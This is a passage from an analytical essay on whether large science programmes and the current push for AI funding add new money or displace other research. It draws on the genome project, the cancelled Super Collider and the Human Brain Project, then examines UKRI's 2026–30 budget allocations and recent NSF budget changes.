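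Politicians' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether the genome programme brought its own money. Pete Domenici, a senator who was then helping to negotiate a deal to reduce the federal deficit, told the July 1990 hearing that the programme was "exciting enough to keep somebody like myself energized". Even Davis, in *Yes*, an essay against the project, granted that it had strong political appeal and compared its visibility to that of putting a man on the moon. Such enthusiasm could produce money that was available only for the genome. But at least some members of the House of Representatives thought the genome and ordinary grants were competing for the same money. The House cut $36 million from the $108 million request for 1991 to protect investigator-led grants. The Senate restored it, and the two chambers settled roughly halfway.

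Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled the NIH budget, from $13.7 billion to $27.2 billion, with rises of 14 to 16 per cent a year according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Every institute grew, but General Medical Sciences grew the least, by 73 per cent. If it had grown as fast as the NIH as a whole, it would have had $271 million more in 2003. The genome institute explains little of that shortfall. It grew by 114 per cent but received only about $32 million more than a proportional share. The institute for infectious diseases received about $1 billion more than its share, much of it for defence against bioterrorism after the anthrax letters of 2001.

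The genome institute received less than 2 per cent of the increase, and we cannot tell from the appropriations how many votes excitement about DNA won for the rest. The doubling therefore cannot be credited to the genome either. The boom also ended abruptly. In 2006 the NIH's appropriation fell for the first time since 1970, and laboratories that had expanded during the boom had to compete for a budget that had stopped growing.

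The sequencers finished in 2003, two years early, after the two agencies had spent $3.8 billion. Janet Stavnezer, who had written in 1990 that most of the genome was junk, later called the project "most important and wonderful". Three former directors of the Department of Energy's biology programme, Patrinos, DeLisi and Galas, wrote in *Notes from a Revolution* (2017) that the objections had been seriously misguided. President Obama cited a consultancy's estimate that the project had generated $796 billion (Morrow, *The Payoff of Big Science*). This doesn't settle premise 4, which requires comparing the project with what biologists would have found with the same money in ordinary grants. But the protesters were wrong to predict drudgery of little value.

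### Genomics after the project

A quarter of a century later, Joyner, Paneth and Ioannidis (2016) made a broader form of the complaint in *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?* They argued that genetics and related subjects had come to dominate medical research while doing little for health. By their count, about $15 billion of the $26 billion that the NIH gave to outside researchers was linked to search terms such as gene, genome, stem cells and regenerative medicine. They also compared the results of this research with earlier promises. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's genome institute, had predicted in 1999 that a few DNA variants would largely explain common diseases and that gene therapy would treat many illnesses. Hundreds or thousands of variants turned out to contribute to each common disease, most of them very slightly.

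Joyner and colleagues found no measurable effect of these ideas on American mortality or life expectancy. They credited recent gains largely to better living conditions and to public health work such as campaigns against smoking, and they thought enthusiasm for genes had made this public health work look old-fashioned. They wanted independent assessors to check whether research promoted on the promise of specific benefits had delivered them, and they wanted the NIH to wind down research that had not.

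The $15 billion is a weak measure of how much other research genomics displaced. The genome institute received less than 2 per cent of the NIH budget in every year from 1990 to 2009. Most of the remaining money must have come through institutes for cancer, the heart and other subjects, whose researchers now routinely study genes. Like a count of grants that mention AI, the total includes money that never left its field. It cannot show how much moved within a field, for example from studies of diet to studies of genes in cardiology.

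In *Will Precision Medicine Lead to a Healthier Population?* (2020), Cooper and Paneth estimated that genomics-related work took roughly half of the NIH's resources and wrote that prevention was getting less and less. They gave the example of the Pima people of Arizona, among whom the prevalence of type 2 diabetes reached 50 per cent. Government researchers had searched there since the 1970s for genes responsible for the disease and found no important mutations, while trials elsewhere showed that modest weight loss could prevent many cases. The community eventually ended the collaboration and started its own campaigns for weight control and exercise. This is good evidence that researchers neglected a promising alternative in one place, but it does not establish how much prevention lost across the NIH, for which Cooper and Paneth gave no yearly figures.

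Several epidemiologists agreed with them. But in *Precision Medicine and Individual Health* (2020), a respondent from Drexel University added that treating high-risk individuals can be worthwhile for them even if it barely changes the health of a population. Defenders of precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes, rely on such cases. A letter answering a newspaper article by Joyner, republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, cited a drug that treats the most common type of lung cancer in the roughly 5 per cent of patients whose tumours carry a particular mutation.

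One of the critics' examples is also out of date. Joyner and colleagues wrote that 60 years after the discovery of the genetic defect behind sickle cell anaemia, no targeted therapy had emerged. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which edits a patient's blood stem cells so that they make a fetal form of haemoglobin. Researchers had found the gene it targets by scanning the DNA of many people for variants linked to fetal haemoglobin, the kind of study that the critics considered least productive. But the treatment costs around $2 million a patient, which fits Joyner and Paneth's (2019) complaint that gene therapy's successes were impressive, rare and enormously expensive.

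Life expectancy is a severe test that most laboratory research would fail after 20 years. Joyner and colleagues did not want to apply it to everything, since they favoured more money for basic science that promises no particular benefit, but they applied it to genomics because its promoters had raised money by predicting better health. The critics were largely right about those predictions in 2016. Their argument that the same billions would have done more good elsewhere was weaker, because they compared genomics with the best results of public health practice rather than with what more funding for public health research would have produced.

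### The collider that Congress cancelled

Physicists had a bigger fight over a more expensive project, the Superconducting Super Collider. According to Cook-Deegan, the White House science office received about ten times as much mail about the collider in 1990 as about the genome project, and it was also mostly hostile. The collider was to be a ring of magnets 87 kilometres around, under the Texas prairie, in which protons would collide at about 20 times the energy of the most powerful machine then running. Its supporters hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle associated with the origin of other particles' mass, and perhaps something nobody had predicted. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion when President Reagan approved the project in 1987 to around $11 billion by 1993.

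Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, became the collider's best-known scientific opponent. Particle physicists often justified their budgets by saying that they studied the most fundamental laws. Anderson had rejected that reasoning in his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, arguing that large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody can work out from the laws for one particle alone. He concluded that the study of each level of complexity is as fundamental as any other. He told Congress that his own field had produced far more useful technology per dollar, and that one machine should not get billions while small research groups lacked money.

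The House voted against the collider in June 1993, the Senate tried to save it, and in October the House prevailed. The government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. Anderson's side had won, but condensed-matter physicists received no windfall. Congress put the following year's $640 million for the collider towards shutting it down. After that there was no collider fund to redistribute, and the government was trying to reduce its deficit.

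The way Congress votes on spending made it unlikely that the collider's money would go to other physics. The collider was in the same bill as dams and other water projects, while the National Science Foundation, which supports many university physicists, was in another bill with housing and veterans' programmes. A member who saved money on the collider could more easily spend it on a harbour than on grants for research on magnets. The Department of Energy did pay for some condensed-matter research from the collider's bill, so a direct transfer was possible there. But the US National Academies found in 2001 that federal spending on physics research had been lower in real terms in 1999 than in 1993. Part of that fall may have been the loss of the collider, but it is still hard to find any sign that other physicists received its money.

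The collider's budget was therefore mostly extra money for physics, in the sense that physics lost it when the project was cancelled. Anderson's fear may still have been justified, because the cancellation does not show what would have happened to other programmes as the project grew. If construction had continued and costs had kept rising, the Department of Energy might have had to cut its smaller programmes to finish a machine that it could not abandon.

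### The brain project and its missing discipline

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two "flagships", each of which could receive up to €1 billion over ten years. Roughly half would come from the European Union and the rest from national funders and the participants. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist in Lausanne who led the project, wanted to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer and had said in 2009 that it could be done within ten years.

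In 2014 the project's leaders produced a plan for the next phase that left out most of cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and thought. That July more than 150 neuroscientists published an open letter to the Commission, and hundreds more soon signed it. They considered the project too narrow and badly run, and asked for an independent review. If the project could not be reformed, they wanted its money to go to investigator-led neuroscience. They also worried about the national contributions, which would have to come from the same agencies that funded other brain research.

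The project appointed a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, head of a large German research centre at Jülich. His committee reported in March 2015 and accepted much of the criticism. It recommended returning cognitive neuroscience to the core of the project, moving power away from a small group of leaders, and concentrating on tools other researchers could use. The three-man executive led by Markram was dissolved.

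The project ended in September 2023, and nobody had simulated a human brain. It had spent about €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million. That year, Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that researchers valued the project's detailed brain atlases and its computing platform, but that many thought the work had remained fragmented.

The Human Brain Project's effect on other neuroscience is harder to trace than the genome project's effect on genetics, because the national contributions came from many agencies. The budget of the European Research Council, the EU's main source of investigator-led grants, grew from about €7.5 billion for 2007–13 to about €13 billion for 2014–20, so the project did not cause a cut there. In 2015 the EU took €2.2 billion out of its research programme, though not from the Council, to support a general investment fund. That was more than five times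 what it spent on the Human Brain Project in ten years. The clearest displacement happened inside the project, where cognitive neuroscientists lost their place in a programme that politicians believed was paying for the study of the brain.

### When the money is additional

A programme is most likely to bring additional money when the people excited by it can increase the total budget. Domenici was negotiating the federal budget, so he could turn his enthusiasm for the genome into a new appropriation. European officials were dividing a research budget fixed for seven years, so however much they admired Markram's plan, they could only pay for it with money already meant for research. Whether supporters can increase the budget matters more than the programme's promise, so excitement about the same technology can add to research in one country and displace it in another.

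Comparing funding with its expected growth, as Cook-Deegan does, is a better test of whether a programme brings its own money than checking whether total funding grew. The comparison is most informative when applied first to the fields closest to the programme. In 1990 the genome project hurt geneticists funded by the institute where it had begun, and had no visible effect on anyone else. An AI programme would likewise threaten other computer science, or statistics grants from the same research council, more than medieval history.

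Of the three programmes, the collider is the least like AI. A condensed-matter physicist had no use for a proton collider but can use an AI model to search for new materials, so money for AI can return to the fields that helped pay for it. AI is more like the brain project when a funder lets people who build models decide what another discipline should study. Cognitive neuroscientists had to mobilise hundreds of colleagues to get back into that project, and a smaller field might not be able to do the same.

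The closest parallel to AI is genomics after 2003, when sequencing became a general tool. Gene-related words spread to more than half of the NIH's outside grants, although the genome institute remained small. If AI spreads in the same way, Cook-Deegan's method won't detect changes within disciplines whose budgets stay the same size.

Private investment sets AI apart from all three projects. The genome project acquired a serious commercial rival, Celera, only near the end, whereas companies spend far more on AI than any research agency could. That private money is additional, because the investors would not have given it to other fields such as botany. Public money for AI may not be. A minister who wants the country to keep up with those companies can ask the treasury for a larger research budget or tell a research council to fund AI from its existing one.

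## The British research budget from 2026 to 2030

The British government has given its main research funder a larger budget and asked it to favour subjects such as AI. The funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), consists of seven research councils, an agency that supports companies, and Research England, which pays block grants to English universities. It has £38.6 billion for the four financial years from April 2026. Its yearly budget rises by about 8 per cent, from £9.2 billion to almost £10 billion.

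Inflation will absorb most of that rise. When the Treasury set the budget in 2025, it assumed inflation of 1.88 per cent a year, or 5.7 per cent over the three years between the first budget and the last. On that assumption, UKRI's budget in 2029–30 will be about 2 per cent, or £200 million, larger in real terms than in the first year.

### The four buckets

UKRI used to publish a total for each council. Its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* now divides the money by purpose, into "buckets".

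| Bucket | What it mainly pays for | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | grants that researchers propose, block grants to universities | £14.5 billion |
| Strategic government and societal priorities | directed programmes in AI, life sciences and other chosen subjects | £8.3 billion |
| Supporting innovative companies | help for businesses to start and grow | £7.4 billion |
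| Enabling and strengthening UK R&D | training, institutes, equipment, international subscriptions | £8.4 billion |

Much research fits more than one bucket. UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, explained in *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI’s budget between 2026 and 2030* that UKRI puts all of each funding scheme in the bucket where it makes the biggest difference. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge therefore counts entirely as curiosity-driven, although it also does applied research. The totals depend on many such decisions, so UKRI could change a bucket's total by moving a scheme, without changing the research.

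### What AI gains and which lines fall

The main budget line for AI is in the bucket for government priorities, which grows from just under £2 billion a year to about £2.2 billion. The figures below are in millions of pounds.

| Line | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 143 | 397 | +254 |
| Wider priorities | 651 | 510 | −141 |
| Large-scale compute | 240 | 135 | −105 |
| Life sciences | 286 | 234 | −52 |
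| All other lines together | about 650 | about 950 | +296 |
| Whole bucket | just under 2,000 | about 2,200 | +252 |

Funding for AI rises by almost exactly as much as the bucket's total. Funding for everything else in the bucket falls by £2 million in cash, or about 5.5 per cent after inflation. AI funding grows by about £230 million in real terms, roughly as much as UKRI's entire budget does.

AI's share of the bucket more than doubles, from 7 per cent in the first year to 18 per cent in the last. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research funding, analysed the tables the day after they came out. Its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) gave the shares as 15 and 32 per cent, but those figures roughly fit AI's share of the money for the sectors in the government's Industrial Strategy, which is only about half the bucket. CaSE found no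 published reason for the amounts that each sector received.

Nobody can tell from the budget totals whether AI's gain came from the three lines that fall, and UKRI doesn't record where the money from those lines went. They lose £298 million between them, but the remaining lines gain £296 million, so the money could equally have gone there, with AI's gain coming from growth in the overall budget. CaSE's percentages imply that about £120 million of the £296 million goes to other Industrial Strategy sectors. The rest goes to programmes outside the sectors, which include a £500 million scheme for the government's "missions".

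A better measure compares AI's funding with what it would have received under ordinary growth, as Cook-Deegan did for the genome project. If every line had grown at the bucket's rate of 13 per cent, AI would have reached about £161 million. It gets £236 million more than that, so the other lines together get £236 million less. If the alternative was equal growth, this is the most that AI can have displaced in the bucket.

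The true figure is smaller if some of AI's money would not have gone to other subjects anyway. The government's announcement of the AI strategy, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, says UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to the AI sector over the four years, making it UKRI's biggest investment area. Some of this pays for work UKRI does on behalf of the science department. If the department would otherwise have paid someone else to do that work, the money was not taken from other subjects. The announcement gives no figure for this work.

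The £105 million fall in large-scale compute may simply follow the construction schedule of a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, since such machines usually cost most while they are being built and installed. Life sciences is a better candidate for displacement, because medical researchers will still have projects to fund in 2029. Even there, the Medical Research Council and the councils' open grant schemes fund a lot of biology from other buckets, so total funding for biology won't necessarily fall by the £52 million lost from this line.

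The largest loss is in wider priorities, and it is the hardest to interpret. CaSE presumed that old commitments were ending and that UKRI was moving the money to the Industrial Strategy sectors. Some of the old commitments may have been for AI. Chapman wrote that UKRI used to fund AI from around a dozen sources and has now gathered much of that into one place. If a council's grant for machine learning ends in 2027 and UKRI pays for its successor from the new AI line, the budget for wider priorities falls and the budget for AI rises, but the same people continue the same research. Readers can't tell from the published figures how much of AI's £254 million replaces earlier AI funding in this way.

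### What the AI money will buy

In February 2026 UKRI published an AI strategy with six priority areas: developing the technology, using it to transform research, training people, getting businesses and public services to adopt it, making it trustworthy, and building data and computing infrastructure. The strategy covers using AI in other sciences and studying its effects as well as building it, so not all of it can count as a gain for computer science.

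The part on transforming research lists engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies as priorities. A biologist who loses a grant from the life sciences line could therefore apply for AI money to study the same disease, if the project used AI. Biology as a whole would lose less than the life sciences line suggests, but the loss would fall more heavily on biologists who have no use for AI in their work.

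The count also excludes AI research in other parts of the budget. UKRI says the £1.6 billion is only part of its investment in AI and expects more as other programmes adopt the technology. Even the £1.6 billion probably includes money from other buckets, because the main AI line would total only £1.3 billion over four years if it reached £397 million in the second year and stayed there.

The strategy gives few grounds for choosing £397 million over, say, £250 million. It promises that by 2031 Britain will be a global leader in several kinds of AI, that science will be faster and more reproducible, and that companies will see measurable gains in productivity. Most of these promises have a date but no number. They resemble the broad promises that Pollock and Williams describe at the start of funding. But AI's recent results in mathematics and biology would also justify more money, and a government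 could reach the same figure because it believed the promises or because it was persuaded by the results. A budget table is poor evidence about premise 2 because it records the decision without the reasons.

### How far protection protects curiosity-driven research

UKRI has repeatedly said that it will protect curiosity-driven research. Its budget for that research is nearly flat in cash, falling 0.4 per cent from £3,653 million in 2026–27 to £3,638 million in 2029–30. Adjusted for inflation at the Treasury's rate of 1.88 per cent a year, the 2029–30 budget is worth £3,440 million in 2026–27 prices, a real fall of 5.8 per cent.

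That inflation assumption now looks too low. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, expects consumer prices to rise by 3.5 per cent in 2027 and inflation to return to 2 per cent in 2028. With one year at 3.5 per cent and two at 2 per cent, the bucket loses 7.5 per cent of its value.

Grants that researchers propose themselves do better, rising from £815 million to £866 million. That is a real gain of 0.5 per cent at the Treasury's rate of inflation, or a real loss of 1.3 per cent at the higher rate. Funding for these grants had just risen sharply, from what Chapman gives as £737 million in 2025–26, so even after inflation it will be slightly higher than before the new system.

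The rest of the bucket, mostly block grants, falls by £66 million in cash terms. UKRI attributes the drop between the first two years to a reorganisation that moves money between buckets, and says its core block grants will keep up with expected inflation. CaSE could not tell whether the money would still support the same research after the move. If it does, the 5.8 per cent fall after inflation is partly an accounting change. UKRI also warns against comparing any of the figures with those from earlier years, because the old budgets used different categories.

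These difficulties have produced very different estimates of how much curiosity-driven research Britain pays for. *Open letter from Ian Chapman to research and innovation community* puts it at around half of UKRI's investment. That figure is correct only if one leaves out the fourth bucket, for training and equipment. The share of the whole budget is about 38 per cent. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Budget breakdown* cites an estimate of 8.8 per cent for what most people would call curiosity-driven research, which is almost exactly what the £815 million represents as a share of the first year's total. This estimate leaves out block grants, although many academics use time paid for by those grants to pursue their own ideas. Chapman's figure includes all the block grants, even whatever universities spend from them on hiring in AI.

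Curiosity-driven research may be losing its share of the budget to business support as well as to AI. The Royal Astronomical Society quotes press reports that support for companies will grow by 19 per cent, faster than the bucket that contains AI.

The protected bucket has another weakness as a safeguard. It fixes an amount of money but not how that money is divided among subjects, so AI's share can still grow if reviewers favour AI proposals. American legislators have tried a different safeguard, a limit on cuts to each directorate of the National Science Foundation, which protects broad subjects directly. UKRI's version lets scientists choose AI when an AI proposal is the best one, but it does little for a field that reviewers no longer find exciting.

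### The physics cuts of 2026

Six weeks after UKRI published its tables, physicists learned that they might lose almost a third of their funding. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), one of UKRI's seven councils, pays for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics, and runs large laboratories that scientists in many other fields use. On 28 January, STFC's executive chair wrote in *To PPAN Community* (Dougherty, 2026) that a sustainable budget for the three subjects was probably about 70 per cent of its 2024–25 level. She asked project leaders how they would cope with cuts of 20, 40 and 60 per cent, and at what point their projects would stop being viable.

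AI was about to gain £254 million a year from the same funder, so it was natural to suspect that the money was coming from physics. In March Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the prime minister how investment in AI and quantum technology was related to the physics cuts. She also called the cuts "wholly unacceptable" that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Onwurah* (2026).

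The final plan, in July, was much milder for physics research but harsh for the laboratories. UKRI published STFC's costs since 2021 along with its forecasts, shown here in millions of pounds.

| | 2021–22 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2029–30 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics, astronomy, nuclear physics | 167 | 206 | 199 | 193 |
| Facilities shared with other sciences | 161 | 182 | 183 | 156 |
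| National laboratories and estates | 102 | 145 | 181 | 167 |
| International facilities | 303 | 335 | 295 | 350 |
| Temporary infrastructure projects | 18 | 124 | 143 | 35 |
| Other, less expected income | 59 | 47 | 31 | −24 |
| Total | 810 | 1,040 | 1,031 | 877 |

The January letter implied about £144 million a year for the three subjects. They will instead get £193 million, 2.7 per cent less than in 2025–26 in cash and about 10 per cent less after inflation at the Treasury's rate. The shared facilities will lose 15 per cent in cash. One laboratory, in a deep mine at Boulby in Yorkshire, will lose 40 per cent of its operating budget.

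Several projects will still lose UKRI funding. UKRI will not pay for British work on a new American collider or for an upgrade to LHCb, an experiment at the European particle physics laboratory CERN. Britain is the experiment's largest partner. UKRI's support for e-MERLIN, a network of seven radio telescopes that includes the Lovell telescope at Jodrell Bank, ends in 2028. *Future of UK physics threatened by ‘ruinous’ funding cuts* (Banks, 2026) quotes LHCb's spokesperson, Tim Gershon, calling the experiment "the canary in the coalmine" for British particle physics and astronomy.

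UKRI's explanation concerns STFC's costs, not AI. STFC's core budget rises only from £835 million in 2025–26 to £842 million in 2029–30, while its costs were on course to exceed £1 billion. Chapman wrote that energy prices and exchange rates had added over £50 million a year to costs during the previous budget period. Exchange rates matter because Britain pays subscriptions to bodies such as CERN in foreign currency. In UKRI's *Open letter to research and innovation community July 2026* (2026), he also cited rising labour costs and a wider range of activities. STFC therefore had to reduce its planned annual costs by £162 million.

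The timing supports him, because most of the growth in STFC's costs and its first cuts came before the new AI budget. STFC reduced the cash value of new grants by 15 per cent in 2025–26. The then science minister, Patrick Vallance, and Chapman told Onwurah's committee that this reduction was unrelated to the new system. Vallance and Chapman (2026) also wrote that most funding for physics research comes from the curiosity-driven bucket, so the money for AI and quantum technology was "not tensioned against" physics, meaning that officials had not weighed one against the other.

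Rathbone, CaSE's deputy director, did not accept rising costs as the whole explanation. In *What is happening with UKRI funding and the STFC cuts?* (2026), Rathbone pointed out that UKRI could have met those costs with more money, savings, or both. More for STFC might have meant less elsewhere, so UKRI had evidently decided that other uses mattered more. In *Significant cuts following STFC prioritisation* (2026), written after the final plan, Rathbone still saw no satisfactory explanation for the flat budget.

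Vallance, Chapman and Rathbone can all be right. AI and particle physics no longer competed for money once UKRI had fixed the size of each bucket, but they did compete while the sizes were being decided, because every pound for one purpose was unavailable for another. Energy prices and exchange rates explain why a flat budget hurt STFC so badly, but not why the budget was flat.

Keeping the three physics subjects at their 2025–26 value after inflation would take about £21 million more in 2029–30, a twelfth of AI's increase. This comparison does not show that AI caused the shortfall, because UKRI could equally have taken the £21 million from its support for companies or from quantum technology. If AI had received nothing extra, ministers might have given the money to either of those instead. The government wanted research to produce economic growth, and it might have left particle physics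 with a flat budget even if nobody had been excited about AI.

A UKRI rule made physics even more vulnerable. Under the Drayson partitions, named after a former science minister, a council should generally deal with rising costs by changing its own plans. Feather (2026), in *An update on UKRI's funding changes*, summarises UKRI's position that physics grants should compete with physics facilities and subscriptions such as CERN's. International costs rise by £55 million between 2025–26 and 2029–30, about the size of the cut physicists feared in January. Part of this rise is due to unusually low payments in 2025–26, but subscriptions still compete with physics grants more directly than AI does.

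Money is temporarily moving towards physics. UKRI will give STFC £135 million over three years on top of its allocation, so that the savings can take effect gradually. UKRI says that every other research council will defer some activity to fund this. Chemists and historians may therefore wait longer for grants because of electricity bills at a physics laboratory, a form of displacement that enthusiasm for AI did not cause.

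The outcry secured a promise to protect postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary research posts after their doctorates, at the level of 2025–26. That level already reflected the 15 per cent cut, so the promise does not reverse it. In theoretical particle physics, STFC's grants initially paid for 41 full-time posts in the 2022 round, and Vallance and Chapman calculated that a round in 2025 would have paid for 25.

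The facility cuts could also hurt AI. Rathbone warned that they might undermine the government's plans for AI and quantum technology, which use some of the same laboratories. The affected facilities include the Diamond Light Source near Oxford, whose X-rays biologists use to determine protein structures like those AlphaFold was trained on. The cuts save £28 million a year across the three main facilities, but if they slow the production of new data, AI research will suffer too.

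### What the budget can and cannot settle

For the government priorities bucket, the tables support a limited version of premise 3. AI's increase takes up the bucket's growth, combined funding for the other lines falls after inflation, and up to £236 million a year may be displacement. The physics cuts add little support. UKRI let an established field shrink while it expanded a favoured one, but most of the pressure came from physics' own costs, and no published document connects the two decisions.

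UKRI no longer publishes a total for each council, so nobody outside it can trace the effect on individual disciplines. According to Rathbone, Chapman told the science committee in February that rebuilding the old figures would take a lot of effort and expense, and that UKRI lacked the necessary data. A soil scientist can see that funding for wider priorities is falling, but not whether funding for soil science is. The tables also contain no results, so they cannot settle premise 4 even where the displacement is clear.

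These plans may soon change. In October 2026 the government cut its departments' capital budgets, which include research, for the second time that year. *The Budget* (Coe, 2026) estimated that the department responsible for UKRI would have about £1 billion less over four years. UKRI must also concentrate £1 billion on "big bets" in selected regional clusters, probably using money from the buckets for government priorities and companies. If UKRI spares AI and cuts other subjects by more than their share, their extra losses will be much clearer evidence of displacement than anything in the original tables.

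## The US National Science Foundation and the problem of other causes

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US government's largest funder of university research in computing, mathematics, the geosciences and the physical sciences. Its research account was $7,176.5 million in both fiscal year 2024 and fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Many fields other than AI have lost a lot of NSF money since 2024. Although the unchanged total should make it easier to measure how much of that loss is due to AI, NSF was changing in several other ways at the same time, and it has published very little about how much of the money went to AI.

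### The same total, divided differently

NSF divides most of its research account among directorates. Six of them cover biology, computing, engineering, the geosciences, mathematics and the physical sciences, and the social sciences. In March 2022 NSF created another, the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, to help turn discoveries into products and businesses. That August the CHIPS and Science Act authorised $20 billion for the technology directorate over five years and $61 billion for the rest of NSF. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. For 2026 Congress had authorised $17.8 billion for the whole agency, but it appropriated $8.75 billion.

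In *IMHO*, Joel Widder (2026) compared the division of the research account in 2024 with NSF's current plan for 2026 to find out who paid for the technology directorate. Widder is an advocate who, in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), counts himself among those who have spent their careers making the case for the agency.

| Part of NSF | Change from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technology directorate | +46% (from $618 million to $901 million) |
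| Six older directorates together | −16% (−$860 million) |
| Social sciences | −40% |
| Biology | −27% |
| Geosciences, without polar research | −22% |
| Engineering | −17% |

Widder's total is right. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, combines research and science education in one figure. Subtracting education leaves $7,176.5 million for research in both 2025 and 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) confirms that Congress funded the agency in 2025 at the 2024 level.

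The figures for individual directorates are harder to check. Zhang (2026) pointed out in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that NSF still had no 2026 totals for them when it sent Congress its 2027 budget request in April. News reports do support Widder on the direction and rough size of the cuts. In June, van Deelen (2026) reported that biology had lost $200 million, and that one unit in mathematics and the physical sciences had lost 30 per cent of a budget of about $260 million.

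The technology directorate gained $283 million, only about a third of what the older directorates lost. According to Widder, most of the rest went to polar programmes, mission support and Integrative Activities, a budget line for programmes that serve several disciplines.

Even the $283 million depends on the starting year. The technology directorate had about $880 million in 2023 and then took the biggest cut of any directorate in 2024. It has gained only about $21 million since 2023, but 144 per cent since 2021, when the programmes it later absorbed were worth $369 million. The six older directorates have lost 17 per cent since 2021, before adjusting for inflation. The longer comparison is better evidence that NSF's priorities have changed, but worse evidence that excitement about AI changed them. Most of the growth followed the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed four months before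 ChatGPT came out, largely out of worry about competition from China.

The technology directorate also pays for much besides AI. By law, 41 per cent of its 2025 budget went to small businesses. Another of its programmes, the Regional Innovation Engines, supports local economies. So the older directorates can have lost at most $283 million to the technology directorate since 2024, and the part that went to AI is probably much smaller.

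### X-Labs and the money held back

*NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* (Mervis, 2026) reported in June that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic science programmes by 20 to 30 per cent or more. NSF gave no explanation, but people inside and outside the agency suspected that it wanted the money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme that its technology directorate had launched the month before.

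An X-Lab is an independent team of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs that NSF pays as it reaches agreed milestones. NSF plans to support perhaps half a dozen, giving each up to $300 million over six years. NSF funds them through a type of contract that is exempt from the rules for ordinary grants. The 2026 appropriation contained no money for the programme. Julia Phillips, a former member of the board that oversaw NSF, told Mervis that the sudden change reflected "a total lack of understanding of how science is done", because new technology also starts from discovery research.

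The sums do not fit the suspicion very well. The $1.5 billion for X-Labs comes to $250 million a year over six years, or $150 million a year over the next decade, which is how NSF has described the investment. Either figure would fit within the technology directorate's gain, but neither comes near the $860 million that the older directorates lost, unless NSF is setting aside several years' money at once.

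*Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) cites a later *Nature* report that the White House was withholding a larger sum, $1 billion of NSF's budget, for a different purpose, a project called Grand Research Challenges. After the fiscal year ended, the New York Times put the amount that NSF had withheld at $1.4 billion, about a fifth of the research account, in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). This sum probably overlaps with Widder's $860 million, so the two should not be added together. Widder compared planned budgets, while the $1.4 billion is money that Congress meant for research that year and NSF held back.

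Brian Stone, who is running NSF until it has a new director, described the Challenges in a September open letter, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026). He wrote that they would be "thesis-driven bets" and that NSF would announce them in the coming weeks and months. By the time of the letter, applicants in established fields had gone most of a year without the money, and NSF had not told them what the money was for.

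No figure has been published for the share of either programme that goes to AI. NSF added three topics to X-Labs in September: AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". Only the first has AI in its title, though teams may well use AI for the other two. Stone's letter lists using AI to speed up discovery as one of NSF's aims, but gives no sum for it. AI will have displaced a large amount of other research at NSF if most of the Challenges concern AI, but its part in these losses will look small if they concern fusion or new materials.

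Expectations about AI may have helped X-Labs even where its projects have nothing to do with AI. Ruiz (2026) interviewed Adam Russell, who runs the programme, for *A New Model for Science Funding*. Russell argued that nobody knows what the world will look like in five or ten years with superintelligence on its way, so NSF should have many different ways of paying for research ready. On that reasoning, NSF would move money from ordinary grants to a new kind of laboratory because of a belief about AI, even if the laboratory studied enzymes, and a count of AI projects would not detect the shift.

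### The $5 billion pledge

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science. The money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and pay for research awards, datasets and facilities, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). At the same hearing, Kratsios said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

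The pledge made the Genesis Mission somewhat more concrete. President Trump had launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 without a defined budget. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the government's supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data in one platform. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. By March 2026 the department had signed agreements with 24 companies, universities and charities, published a list of 26 scientific challenges and invited applications.

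Some money for this kind of work looks additional. A budget law of July 2025, separate from the annual appropriations, gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and gave the agency that maintains nuclear weapons $115 million for AI. The $5 billion does not look additional, because Kratsios said it would come from agencies that already pay for other research. His is the most direct official statement in the United States that money for AI will come from existing science budgets.

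It is still unclear how much other fields will lose. Kratsios didn't say how the $5 billion would be divided among agencies, and some of it may cover AI research they already support. NSF alone had planned to spend roughly $960 million on AI in 2025. If agencies reach the target mainly by counting such work, the pledge will displace very little other research. Some of the money may also go to scientists in other fields who use AI.

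### Fewer grants, and NSF's explanations

NSF had awarded 6,200 grants by 17 September 2026, two weeks before the fiscal year ended. It had awarded 8,600 by the same date in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports these figures from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal research grants.

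Zhang compared the number of grants in mathematics and the physical sciences by early September with the average for 2021 to 2024.

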